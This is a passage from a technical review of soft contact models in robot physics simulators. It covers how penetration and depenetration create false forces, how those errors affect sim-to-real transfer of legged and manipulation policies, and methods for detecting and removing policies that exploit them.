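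All these tests compare motion, because real solid objects don't overlap, so there is no penetration depth to measure. Sand is an exception because a foot sinks into it. In *Simulating Robotic Locomotion in Sand*, MuJoCo's soft contact matched the measured sinkage only after tuning.

### What soft contact changes in a simulated robot

Le Lidec and colleagues implemented several engines' contact solvers in one program, with the same collision detection and equations of motion. Any difference between two runs therefore comes from the contact model or its solver.

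The gap under a sliding body in MuJoCo's convex formulation depends on the time step. Without added compliance, a body sliding at speed $v_t$ with friction coefficient $\mu$ floats at a height of

$$\delta = h\,\mu\,v_t$$

where $h$ is the time step. At 1 m/s, with a coefficient of 0.8 and a step of 2 ms, the gap is 1.6 mm. In the experiments, a sliding cube began to bounce slightly and lost energy at a different rate from the exact solution. The error disappears when the body stops sliding, and a shorter step reduces it.

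Le Lidec and colleagues pushed a standing quadruped, Solo-12, with a horizontal force. When they added compliance along the ground as well as perpendicular to it, the feet oscillated sideways where dry friction would have held them still. But compliance also usefully removed the opposing forces that some rigid solvers create between the feet, which cancel out and don't move the robot.

Whether such errors affect walking depends on the ground. The same quadruped walked under model predictive control, which repeatedly plans the next movements from the robot's current state. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, it walked at nearly the same speed with every contact model. On slippery ground with bumps of about 10 cm, its speeds with two approximate models, the convex model and RaiSim's, were clearly different from its speed with the most exact formulation.

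The flat-ground result suggests that feedback can hide a lot of contact error, because the controller corrects small deviations before they grow. But this controller tracked a target speed and did not have millions of attempts in which to find a flaw. Le Lidec and colleagues also did not compare the simulated walking with a real Solo-12, so the experiment shows how much the models differ but not which one best matches a real robot.

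### Moving a scene or policy to a second engine

An unwanted push can differ greatly between engines, and even the ranking of the engines can change. Zhou and colleagues pressed RoboTwin's 10-gram can straight down into the floor of its basket and recorded the can's top speed as each engine pushed it out.

| Engine and setting | Peak speed from 10 mm of overlap | Peak speed from 20 mm of overlap |
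|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin settings | 0.04 m/s | 4.20 m/s |
| MuJoCo, default | 0.24 m/s | 1.05 m/s |
| Bullet, default | 0.26 m/s | 1.02 m/s |
| Bullet, error correction raised to 0.8 | 2.63 m/s | 10.22 m/s |

PhysX pushed objects apart the most slowly at 10 mm of overlap, but at 20 mm it pushed them apart four times as fast as MuJoCo did. A throw that relied on the 20 mm overlap in PhysX would therefore lose most of its speed in MuJoCo, while a throw that worked in MuJoCo might work almost unchanged in Bullet. Success in a second engine is weak evidence that a behaviour is physically realistic, because both engines may produce the same false force.

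Zhou and colleagues also ran 13 difficult collision scenes in PhysX, MuJoCo and Rigid IPC, a simulator that guarantees objects don't overlap at the end of a step. Twelve scenes showed no excess speed in any engine. In the remaining scene, a heavy cube landed on a light one, and PhysX threw the light cube out at 63 m/s, nearly five times the speed free fall could have produced. In MuJoCo and Rigid IPC, nothing moved faster than about 3 m/s. This time the overlap was real and reached 32 mm.

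Grasps provide the clearest case of behaviour that doesn't survive in another simulator. *GRIP* (2025) tested candidate grasps for robot hands in Isaac Gym and in a simulator that prevents overlap. In many of the grasps that passed in Isaac Gym, the hand and object overlapped, and these grasps failed in the second simulator. The grasps were generated hand poses, so the comparison doesn't show that a policy had learned to seek false support.

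With walking policies, other differences between engines often make it hard to tell whether contact caused a failure. *SKooP* (2026) moves a quadruped policy from Isaac Gym to MuJoCo. The policy failed in MuJoCo when the motors' rotors had no inertia, which is the default in Isaac Gym. Someone who saw only this result could easily have blamed the change of contact model. With a small rotor inertia, the policy no longer fell, though it followed turning commands less accurately than in Isaac Gym.

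*A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) attributes the differences it found to contact. Under one policy, the robot's body swung from side to side in Isaac Gym, while its feet drifted in MuJoCo. The drift came from how MuJoCo handles friction, so the case provides little evidence about overlap or bounce. *PolySim* (2025) trains humanoid policies in several engines and tests them in MuJoCo, which was not used in training. This checks whether a policy depends on one engine's peculiarities, but it doesn't isolate the effect of contact, because everything else changes too.

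### Failures on real robots

The strongest evidence that soft contact can spoil transfer comes from Bagajo and colleagues. Their simulated quadruped learned stable gaits on a penalty-spring floor, but those gaits didn't transfer to hardware. Policies trained with a smoothed version of hard contact did walk on a real ANYmal D robot. The smoothed model multiplies the hard contact force by a factor that rises gradually as the surfaces approach.

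The comparison is close to the direct test, but Bagajo and colleagues report neither the number of trials nor a measure of failure for the soft-contact policies. They cite their earlier work for the finding, and the successful transfer they describe from that work was to a hard-contact simulation. It is also unclear why the soft-contact gaits failed. A robot that relied on a rebound might have lost height on real ground, or it might equally have stumbled because its feet stopped sooner than in training.

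Other researchers place most of the blame elsewhere. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, attribute failed transfers mainly to motor behaviour and communication delays, although they cite inaccurate ground contact as a further cause. They also show why the causes are hard to separate. If a simulator's contact model is wrong, the error enters the equations of motion in the same place as an error in motor torque:

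$$M\ddot q + C + G + \tau_\text{contact} = \tau_\text{motor} + \tau_\text{error}$$

The first three terms describe inertia, velocity effects and gravity, and $\tau_\text{error}$ covers everything the simulator gets wrong. You can work out the total from a robot's joint movements, but not its parts. Cha and colleagues made use of this by adding torques from a randomly generated neural network during training, with a new network in each episode. Their 100 kg humanoid then walked without further training. The result doesn't show whether the added torques made up for errors in the contact, the motors or both.

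A better way to find the cause is to change one part of the simulator and keep the rest fixed. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) does this for a quadruped's legs. It compares the force under a real foot with the force in simulations that use different leg models but vary contact in the same way. This matters because an error in the simulated leg may produce a wrong foot force that looks like a contact error.

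Inaccurate collision shapes may also cause failures when policies move to real robot hands. In *MuJoCo Playground*, Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to turn a cube in a robot hand and ran it ten times on hardware. It completed between 1 and 27 rotations before failing, with a median of 3.5. The cube most often got stuck between the fingers and the palm. Zakka and colleagues suggest using more accurate collision shapes and better camera coverage, and also mention flexing in the low-cost hand. They don't attribute the failures to contact softness.

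Discouraging overlap during training may help controllers transfer to real robots. *ConCent* (2026) attributes the robust transfer of IndustReal, the peg-insertion system of Tang and colleagues, to policy updates that account for penetration and to rewards based on how well the parts line up. The benefit therefore can't be assigned to the penetration measure alone.

Contact errors can also make comparisons between policies misleading, even when no policy exploits them. Zhou and colleagues changed the single constant that caused RoboTwin's false contacts and ran new episodes of the five container tasks. One model's successes rose from 89 to 98 out of 100. The repaired engine ranked five models in the same order as tests on a real robot, while the original engine put a different model first. In RoboDojo, another benchmark, removing the episodes with contact errors didn't change the ranking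 of eight models. The effect of contact errors on predictions of real performance therefore depends heavily on the task.

### Policies trained with soft contact do walk

Many policies trained in MuJoCo work on real robots. Zakka and colleagues trained a Unitree Go1 quadruped to follow speed commands, balance on two legs and get up after a fall, and these skills all transferred to the real robot without further training. Their walking policies also ran on three humanoids, including the Berkeley Humanoid, which walked on rigid, soft and slippery surfaces. A gait that depended on the exact rebound of one simulated floor would probably have failed on some of these surfaces.

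*Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo* (2025) describes a controller that plans with MuJoCo while the real robot moves. The developers report that moderate sinking into the simulated ground caused no problems on hardware, but slipping did, and they had to change a solver setting to reduce it. The controller isn't a learned policy, but it optimises its movements against a soft floor, so it could in principle have planned movements that relied on false forces.

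A few millimetres of overlap might not matter, for two reasons. First, a foot resting 2 mm below the floor surface has much the same effect as a leg that is 2 mm shorter, and most floors are uneven by more than that. Second, a default MuJoCo contact takes about 20 ms to stop a landing foot, and a policy that acts 50 times a second issues only one command in that time. The next command is based on the robot's new state, so it can correct for a landing that differed from the simulated one.

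Training also prepares policies for simulator errors. According to *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026), policies transfer through system identification and domain randomisation, in which the simulator's physical properties are varied during training. *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* varies contact softness, but Acosta, Yang and Posa note that researchers rarely randomise any contact parameter except friction. They suggest that accurately simulated impacts may therefore have contributed to successful transfers. Possibly, though, these gaits don't depend much on the details of impact.

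A policy trained with soft contact can still walk on real ground, and one that does can't have relied entirely on false forces. But developers who plan to use a robot take steps to discourage exploits, so their success doesn't show that policies trained with soft contact generally avoid them. Cha and colleagues, for example, used a reward that penalises heavy impacts, excessive energy use, unstable oscillation and jerky actions, so a policy would lose points for tapping the floor or stamping. Zakka and colleagues describe repeatedly adjusting the reward and retraining, occasionally after a trial on the robot, so the policies they deployed had already been through several rounds of human selection. A policy trained only for speed in a standard benchmark has had neither these penalties nor this selection.

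Success on a robot is also a coarse measure. *Physically Accurate Rigid-Body Dynamics in Particle-Based Simulation* (2026) argues that transfer rates reflect real-world errors and policy design choices as well as the solver's accuracy. A quadruped counts as a success if it follows speed commands on concrete, even if its feet strike the ground much harder than they did in simulation. The result wouldn't show the extra wear on its gearboxes.

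## How can a contact exploit be detected and removed?

To detect a contact exploit, the developer has to compare the simulated contact with the surface they intend to simulate and, where the two differ, find out whether the policy's score depends on the difference. A policy that gains from a springy floor isn't necessarily exploiting the simulator, because real floors also store energy and push back.

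### How much a real surface can help

McMahon and Greene (1979), in *The Influence of Track Compliance on Running*, timed eight men running on surfaces of different stiffness. They estimated the stiffness of concrete at 4,400 kN/m or more. They built a plywood track with movable supports, which they set to 195 and 100 kN/m, and they laid out a row of foam-rubber pillows with a stiffness of about 14 kN/m under a running foot. On the pillows, each foot stayed down 2.3 times as long as on hard ground and the body travelled 1.6 times as far during that time, so the runners ran at only 70% of their hard-ground speed.

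A track with a firmer spring can make people run faster. McMahon and Greene's model predicted a slight gain on tracks of intermediate stiffness, and Harvard University built an indoor track about three times as stiff as a runner's leg. Good runners ran the mile there about 5 seconds, or 2%, faster than usual, though this figure comes from early experience with the track, not a controlled comparison.

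Springy ground can also save energy. In *Energetics and mechanics of human running on surfaces of different stiffnesses*, Kerdok, Biewener and colleagues (2002) found that lowering the surface stiffness from 945 to 75 kN/m cut runners' energy use by 12%. *Reduced Prosthetic Stiffness Lowers the Metabolic Cost of Running* (2022) cites this result and attributes it mainly to energy that the surface returned. Sprinters may not benefit, since *Track compliance does not affect sprinting performance* reports no difference in 60-metre times across three tracks.

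MuJoCo's default contact supports a steady load like a spring of about 250 kN/m when the foot has an effective mass of 5 kg. That is close to the stiffness of the firmer plywood track, while concrete is at least 17 times stiffer. A policy that uses this softness may be realistic for a robot that will run on a wooden track but an exploit for one that will run on concrete. The simulated contact must also return the same amount of energy as the real surface, because a springy floor and a heavily damped one can have the same stiffness.

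### Overlap and contact force

The first check is penetration depth. A developer should log the signed distance at every contact and every physics step, after allowing for any margin around the shapes. Logging only once per action can miss the deepest part of a 20 ms landing if the policy acts 50 times a second.

The logged depths need to be compared with how deep the robot rests while standing still and how deep it sinks when dropped with its motors off. In *CENIC*, Kurtz and Castro (2025) dropped an unpowered model of the Spot quadruped onto the ground with a time step of 1 ms. It sank up to 3.1 cm in MuJoCo, compared with 6.4 mm in their own simulator, also called CENIC. No policy was running, so a depth of 3 cm is not by itself evidence of an exploit.

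A foot is suspicious if it sinks deeper into the ground than its landing speed and load can explain. With MuJoCo's default contact settings, a free body sinks about 7.4 mm for each metre per second of landing speed, and the weight on a leg adds to that. It is also worth investigating a foot that stays deep long after landing, or one that sinks deeper as the score rises during training. Plotting depth and score for saved copies of the policy from different stages of training is an easy way to check for the latter.

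The next check compares peak normal force with body weight. Over a full stride of a steady gait on flat ground, the vertical contact forces must average to the robot's weight under any contact model. If they don't, a contact is probably missing from the log, or something else is pushing on the robot.

The peak impact force depends on how quickly the foot stops. McMahon and Greene measured a force spike that often exceeded five times body weight on hard ground and largely disappeared on plywood. Suppose a 50 kg robot lands at 1 m/s on a foot that responds like a 5 kg mass. If the foot stops in 2 ms, the impact force averages about 2,500 N, or five times the robot's weight. MuJoCo's default contact produces only about 500 N. A peak that is too low for the touchdown speed therefore suggests that the simulated floor is cushioning the robot. If the peak is too high and the foot then rises faster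 than the leg is lifting it, this suggests that the physics engine is ejecting the foot.

These comparisons require accurate forces. MuJoCo's manual describes an option, fwdinv, that recalculates the forces from the resulting motion and records the difference. A large difference means the solver stopped before finding a good answer. When comparing runs with different time steps, a developer should also compare impulses (force multiplied by time), because the peak force recorded during a short impact depends on when the engine samples it.

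The most useful test for a grasp is to open the fingers. A real object would then fall unless something else supported it, so an object that stays attached to the open gripper has false support. Switching off the finger motors is less conclusive because joint friction can keep a real hand closed.

### An energy balance over one stride

An energy balance shows whether the floor is returning too much energy or creating it. Over one stride,

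$$\Delta E = W_\text{motor} - W_\text{loss} - W_\text{in} + W_\text{out} + U$$

Here $\Delta E$ is the change in the robot's kinetic and gravitational energy, and $W_\text{motor}$ is the net work of its motors. Joint damping and sliding feet remove $W_\text{loss}$. The feet do work $W_\text{in}$ on the floor as they sink, and the floor does work $W_\text{out}$ on them as they rise. $U$ is the part of $\Delta E$ that the other terms don't account for. The stride should start and end with every foot in the air or, for a walking robot, at the same point in the gait, so that energy stored in the contacts cancels.

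Each work term is a sum of force times velocity times time step. The velocity has to be the average of its values before and after the step. For a mass $m$ under a force $F$, the engine sets $m(v'-v)=Fh$, and therefore

$$\tfrac12 m\,(v'^2-v^2) = Fh\,\frac{v+v'}{2}$$

If the sum uses only the old velocity, it omits $(Fh)^2/2m$ at every step. For a 1 kg foot under a 300 N force with a 2 ms time step, that is 0.18 J per step, which would soon add up to far more than the quantities of interest.

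In this example with invented numbers, a 20 kg robot runs at constant speed on simulated concrete, taking 0.4 seconds per stride. Its joints and sliding feet lose 12 J per stride, and its feet put 8 J into the floor. The developer has measured a restitution of 0.3 between the real foot and concrete, so the floor should return 9% of those 8 J. The table compares a floor that returns this amount with two that don't.

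| Energy per stride (invented) | Realistic floor | Floor that returns too much | Floor that creates energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net motor work | 19.3 J | 14.0 J | 9.0 J |
| Lost in joints and sliding | −12.0 J | −12.0 J | −12.0 J |
| Put into the floor | −8.0 J | −8.0 J | −8.0 J |
| Returned by the floor | 0.7 J | 6.0 J | 11.0 J |
| Change in the robot's energy | 0 J | 0 J | 0 J |
| Share returned | 9% | 75% | 138% |

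The floor that returns 75% of the energy it receives saves the motors 5.3 J per stride, or 13 W. It creates no energy, but on real concrete the motors would have to do 38% more work to keep the same gait. The floor that returns 138% gives back more energy than it receives, which no passive surface can do. A developer who logged only the robot's own energy would see no change over the stride in any of the three cases.

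The unexplained term $U$ measures energy that no logged force supplied. For instance, an engine that separates bodies by moving them directly adds about 2 J each time it lifts this robot by 1 cm. But $U$ can also have a source unrelated to contact. According to MuJoCo's manual, the polynomial that defines joint damping can inject energy if the user chooses unsuitable coefficients, and the compiler doesn't check for this. A damping torque of $-(v-0.5\,v|v|)$, for example, resists joint motion below 2 radians per second and drives it above that speed.

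An energy balance can't detect false support, which involves no work. It can also miss a small unwanted bounce among larger losses.

### Dropping the foot without a controller

A drop test measures bounce more directly. The developer drops the robot's foot, or a simple body with the same contact settings and effective mass, and divides its separation speed by its approach speed. If the average ratio exceeds the restitution measured on the real surface, the simulated contact bounces too much.

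A drop test needs several starting heights, because the result can depend on when within a time step the foot lands. For a landing at 1 m/s and a 2 ms step, ten heights 0.2 mm apart spread the landings across the whole step. If the results vary widely, there is a numerical error that a policy could exploit by timing its footfalls. Starting the foot at rest 1 cm inside the floor tests for the launches that a careless reset can cause.

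The developer can isolate the integrator's errors by removing all damping, since the body should then keep bouncing to the same height. Kurtz and Castro did this with a ball dropped from 1 m, which bounced 11 times in 10 seconds. The energy error fell in proportion to the time step with their standard method, and in proportion to the square of the time step with a second-order method.

The drop test uses no motors, so it can't rule out an exploit that depends on pressing a foot into the floor. It does show how the floor acts on an unpowered body, and it takes seconds to run.

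### Replaying the policy

The remaining checks run the trained policy again under different physics. The developer should first halve the time step and double the number of physics steps per action, so that the policy acts at the same rate. A sharp drop in the score suggests that the policy depends on a time-step error. If the score stays the same, the floor may still be too soft or too springy, because those faults barely depend on the time step.

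This check is only informative if the contact itself stays the same, and some engines change it automatically with the time step. At 60 steps per second, MuJoCo's refsafe setting raises the default contact time constant from 20 ms to 33 ms, but at 120 it leaves the default unchanged. The floor is therefore stiffer at 120 steps per second unless the developer sets the time constant to 33 ms in both runs. MuJoCo's new discrete integrator also changes the contact. It adds damping that grows with the ratio of time step to time constant, so a shorter time step can make the contact bouncier even though the simulation is more accurate.

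Changing the integrator is another way to test for numerical error. MuJoCo offers fourth-order Runge–Kutta (RK4), which evaluates the forces four times per step. According to the manual, RK4 is qualitatively better than the single-step methods for systems that nearly conserve energy, even when those methods use a quarter of the time step. It can be less stable with strong damping, so a failure under RK4 is weak evidence that the controller relied on numerical error.

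The second replay makes the contact stiffer in stages, perhaps with time constants of 20, 15 and 10 ms. The developer then plots the score against the energy the floor returns or, if the policy may be relying on cushioning, against peak force. If the policy is using an exploit, its score should fall gradually as the false benefit shrinks.

The final replay uses another engine. Its contact settings have to represent the same surface. Copying the numbers across is not enough, and a drop test in both engines is a good way to check the match. Success in the second engine is only weak evidence that the policy is sound. A failure there could also come from differences in friction, motor models or collision shapes, which have to be ruled out.

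### Why an honest gait can fail these checks

A realistic gait may fail a replay because it is fragile. If the feet sink 5 mm less into the floor, each foot lands at a different time and has a different clearance as it swings forward. A policy trained without such changes may trip, even if it gained nothing from the softer floor.

People also do worse when the surface changes. McMahon and Greene's runners lost 30% of their speed on the pillows, even though they had not been exploiting the concrete. Runners can also adapt in a way that a fixed policy may not. According to *Reduced Prosthetic Stiffness Lowers the Metabolic Cost of Running*, runners adjust their legs to keep the combined stiffness of leg and surface constant.

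A control experiment helps distinguish a fragile gait from one that exploits the simulator. The developer can make a change unrelated to contact, such as adding 5% to the torso's mass or delaying the motors by a few milliseconds. If such changes hurt the policy as much as a stiffer floor does, the gait is probably fragile. If the policy still works with them but fails when the floor returns less energy, an exploit is more likely.

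Briefly retraining the policy on the corrected floor provides further evidence. A fragile policy should recover most of its score with a similar gait, whereas one that relied on false energy should need more effort or score lower. The result isn't conclusive either, since a springy floor may simply have made the task easier to learn.

A developer should compare averages over many episodes, because single runs are especially misleading. Kurtz and Castro replayed a recorded robot task in their simulator and got the same overall behaviour but different trajectories, which they attribute partly to chaotic motion.

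### Limiting the push and cleaning up resets

If the excess energy comes from depenetration, the most direct remedy is to cap the speed at which the engine separates overlapping bodies. NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* gives 3.0 as an example of a reasonable cap for keeping bodies that start out overlapping from exploding apart.

A 3 m/s cap on depenetration speed prevents explosions but is still high for a robot, since a 1 kg body can leave contact with 4.5 J and rise 46 cm. A cap of 0.3 m/s would limit the rise to about 5 mm, but clearing 1 cm of overlap would then take at least 33 ms, giving a policy more time to use the overlap as false support.

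A cap may not cover every overlap. Epic Games' Unreal Engine documentation describes a per-body limit that applies when a body appears or is teleported inside another, but not when normal movement causes the overlap. The limit can therefore prevent a launch at a reset, but not one that a policy causes by stamping. With the limit at zero, bodies can stay at rest while overlapping.

Developers can avoid the reset problem by rejecting start states with too much overlap. In a soft contact model, a sensible limit is slightly more than the resting depth.

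Rejecting random starting poses in which bodies overlap takes extra computing time. If one pose in ten passes, each episode needs ten attempts on average. Rejection can also remove poses the robot needs to learn from, such as a hand closed tightly around a cup. Moving the bodies apart before the episode starts keeps more of these poses but alters them. Neither method prevents overlaps that the policy creates later.

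### Adding damping

If the floor returns too much energy, the developer can add damping. Doubling the damping ratio of a critically damped contact reduces the rebound speed from 13.5% to about 5% of the approach speed.

In MuJoCo, raising the damping ratio from 1 to 2 also makes the contact softer, which increases the resting depth from 0.37 to 0.83 mm. To double the damping without changing the stiffness, the developer has to halve the time constant as well. The contact then takes about 80 ms to reduce an overlap to 37% of its starting depth, compared with 43 ms before. The floor's first push against a foot landing at 1 m/s doubles from about ten to twenty times gravity.

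More damping can make the simulation less realistic, because objects do bounce off real surfaces such as wood. If the simulator uses penalty springs and a long time step, the added damping can throw a light foot upward.

### Changing the reward

A developer can leave the contact model unchanged and subtract points for behaviour that exploits it. The most direct option is to penalise overlap between bodies. The penalty should apply only beyond the resting depth, or a heavy robot will lose points for standing still. A firm grip sinks deeper than a loose one in soft contact, so a robot hand trained with this penalty may also learn to grip too gently.

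Penalising impact force works less well on a soft simulated floor, because the floor reduces that force. In the earlier example, a landing at 1 m/s produced a force of one body weight in simulation and five on hard ground. A penalty based on the simulated force would be too small for such a heavy stamp.

Foot speed just before touchdown doesn't have this problem, because the contact hasn't yet affected it. Limiting it to 0.3 m/s would keep a free body's landing depth in MuJoCo's default contact to about 2 mm, but would make the gait more cautious. McMahon and Greene took 0.73 m/s as a typical downward body speed for a human runner at contact, so a robot with this limit would have to draw its legs up as it landed or avoid running.

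All these penalties leave the false force in the simulator, and a policy will still use it if the exploit adds more reward than the penalty subtracts. Varying the contact settings and time step between episodes makes precisely timed exploits less reliable, but it doesn't help if every setting in the range makes the floor too soft.

### Making MuJoCo's contact stiffer

A floor that is too soft can be stiffened in MuJoCo by shortening the contact's time constant. At a given impedance, the depth to which a resting body sinks is proportional to the square of the time constant, while the depth it reaches on landing is proportional to the time constant itself. The table gives both depths for a free body on one contact point, with default impedance and a damping ratio of 1. The landing depths assume a very short time step.

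| Time constant | Resting depth | Depth after landing at 1 m/s | Longest time step refsafe allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | 0.83 mm | 14.7 mm | 20 ms |
| 20 ms (default) | 0.37 mm | 7.4 mm | 10 ms |
| 10 ms | 0.11 mm | 3.7 mm | 5 ms |
| 4 ms | 0.02 mm | 1.5 mm | 2 ms |

Halving the default time constant reduces the resting depth by a factor of 3.4 instead of 4, because impedance is lower in a shallower contact.

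Whether shortening the contact time constant requires more simulation steps depends on the current time step. A simulation that runs at 2 ms can halve the default time constant without extra steps. One that runs 60 times a second can't go below 33 ms unless it takes shorter steps, and a time constant of 10 ms would require at least 200 steps per second, more than three times as many.

For a 2 ms step, a time constant of 10 ms is better than refsafe's limit of 4 ms, because at the limit the body can rebound at up to a quarter of its approach speed. With a time constant of five times the time step, as here, stepping through the same equations gives a rebound of 9% to 15% of the approach speed, close to the 13.5% expected in continuous time.

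Overly rigid contacts may also jitter, according to Rapier's documentation, and they require more computation. Kurtz and Castro measured the computing time in CENIC by simulating 20 spheres and cubes dropped into a bin. Simulating 10 seconds took 0.34 seconds with a contact stiffness of 10,000 N/m and 1.74 seconds with 100 million N/m, about ten times the stiffness they give for steel. CENIC can handle such stiff contact because it varies its time step.

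### Short steps only when they are needed

Adaptive integration shortens the time step during a collision and lengthens it afterwards. At each step, CENIC calculates the next state twice, once in a single full step and once in two half steps. The difference between the two results is an estimate of the error. If it exceeds a tolerance that the user has set, CENIC discards the result and tries again with a shorter step. For a method whose error per step grows with the square of the step length, the new step is roughly

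$$h_\text{new} = h\,\sqrt{\frac{\text{tolerance}}{\text{error}}}$$

An error four times too large therefore halves the step.

Kurtz and Castro compared fixed and adaptive time steps on a difficult scene in which a robot drops a spatula, a spoon and a mug into a thin-walled bin and then tips them onto a wire dish rack. With a fixed time step, they needed a step of 1 ms to remove all visible errors, and the simulation ran at 21% of real-time speed. With adaptive steps, it ran without visible errors at 342% of real-time speed, about 16 times as fast.

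CENIC doesn't guarantee accurate energy. It measures error only in positions, because velocity changes so abruptly in a collision that including it would force very short steps. Kurtz and Castro also prefer their first-order method to a second-order one that conserved energy better, because the second-order method took 5 to 20 times as long in the cluttered bin. A developer who wants to rule out false bounce should therefore run the drop test in CENIC too. Thin objects can also still pass into each other, though a tighter tolerance usually prevents this.

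*Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* adds adaptive integration to MJX. The resulting software, DiffMJX, reduced the error in the outcome of a simulated cube bounce by several orders of magnitude for the same computing time. Each parallel simulation has its own step sizes, so a collision in one doesn't slow down the others. The program takes longer to compile because the compiler must allow for the maximum number of steps the user permits. When a controller learns from exact derivatives, saving more intermediate states speeds up the calculation but uses more of the graphics processor's memory.

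Adaptive integration removes errors caused by the time step, but it doesn't change how soft the simulated floor is. With MuJoCo's default contact settings, DiffMJX would more accurately calculate the motion for a contact with a 20 ms time constant, but a policy could still exploit the cushioning. The developer still has to choose a stiffness and damping that match the real surface.

CENIC is currently better suited to checking policies than to training them. If a policy acts 50 times a second, a million actions take 20,000 seconds of simulated time. Simulating them at the speed of the dish-rack test would take about 1.6 hours on one processor thread, and training can require far more than a million actions. Checking a policy by replaying 100 episodes of 20 seconds each would take about ten minutes at the same speed.
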